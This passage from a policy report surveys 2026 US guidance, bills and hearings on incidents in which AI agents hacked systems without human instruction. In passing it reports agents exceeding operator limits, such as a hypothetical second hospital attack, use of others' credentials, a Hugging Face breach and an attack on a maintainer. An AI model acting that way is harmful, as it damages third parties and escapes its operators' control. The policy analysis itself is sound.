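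An attacker could also lose control of an agent. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to attack one hospital and nothing else, and it also attacks a second. Nobody directed the second attack, and it broke a limit that the agent's operator had set. Read literally, the October definition makes this a control incident with the criminal as operator. The agencies presumably did not have such a case in mind, and the second hospital could hardly tell from its own logs whether the criminal had ordered the attack.

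*US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports mixed reactions from security specialists to the alert and to Countershift, an FBI programme for strengthening organisations' defences. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos calls the response late. If the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, Thomas wants the fourth to hear about it in time to act. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security compares the government's job to a weather station's and thinks the government is doing it, but notes that organisations may later have to answer for what they did after a warning.

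The same could happen to developers that ignore the October guidance. If courts use NIST's publications to judge reasonable care, as Wallsten and Lam expect, a victim's lawyer could ask why a developer did not follow practices that three agencies recommended.

### Bills that would require reports

Several 2026 bills would replace voluntary notice with a legal duty. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to tell the federal government about serious safety failures, cybersecurity breaches and other high-risk incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Including safety failures matters here because a failure can be serious without an attacker or a data breach.

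The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran introduced with Ted Lieu in July, combines reporting with a power to intervene. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that developers would have to preserve forensic records of incidents, and that federal officials could order them to slow or shut down a system considered capable of catastrophic harm. The bill would apply to AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). A smaller developer would therefore have no duties under the bill, even if it had a serious control incident. The threshold for a shutdown order also seems high, since the attack on Hugging Face probably would not have counted as catastrophic.

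The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, relies more on standards. NIST would have a year after enactment to write standards for agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). They would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Gottheimer wants companies to be able to identify the agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them". That would help a victim find the right developer if the agent carried a valid identity, but not if it used somebody else's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did. In *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, published by Gottheimer's office, the security company Palo Alto Networks endorses the bill and praises its support for monitoring and identity verification.

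Axios also reports that a bill from Senator Mark Warner would have the Federal Trade Commission set up independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents.

### Bills that would create investigators

Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, introduced in September, would create a board that could investigate how training had produced an agent's behaviour without the developer's agreement. METR needed that agreement. Johnson describes a board of five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with a staff of engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It could subpoena witnesses and would study near misses as well as completed hacks.

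The board would not assign fault or legal liability. This could make witnesses more willing to talk, and it would let the board describe the model as the source of an incident without implying that its developer was innocent. But the board would review only hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. Breaches of US government websites would qualify, while Hugging Face might have to argue that it counts as critical infrastructure. The public attack on the matplotlib maintainer would not qualify.

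The idea has support from both parties. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported another such proposal on 18 November, after a series of technology outages. Lawmakers also proposed safeguards for the federal government's own agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers.

### Whether existing law is enough

The House Oversight Committee discussed the agent hacks on 2 December. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called for compulsory testing and incident reports. Republican Eric Burlison wanted to know first where existing laws fall short, and mentioned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He also warned that a regulation might take two or three years to develop,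 by which time the technology would probably look entirely different.

Criminal liability under the hacking law requires a specific intent to access a computer without authorisation, but in many of the incidents no human asked for or suggested a break-in. The lack of a human instruction, which makes an event a control incident, also makes the developer hard to prosecute. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested amending the law so that developers are criminally liable for hacks by their agents.

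Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, told the committee that the incidents "trace back to human decisions". People designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the tests, and Chilson thinks the law can require them to do so with reasonable care. This is a good argument about responsibility, and it is compatible with treating the model as the threat source, because reasonable care includes guarding against what an agent is likely to do without being told to. But a rule requiring reasonable care mostly takes effect after harm has occurred, and it does not by itself require developers to report near misses.

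In November, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released the most recent proposal, an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which aims to do more to prevent incidents. It would require AI companies to publish and enforce safety frameworks and would set civil penalties for violations. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would give the maintainer, the gym and Hugging Face a clearer claim than the October guidance does, because they wouldn't have to show that an agent broke its operator's rules.

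None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so most sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control both houses. They promised investigations and new rules at the December hearing, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.
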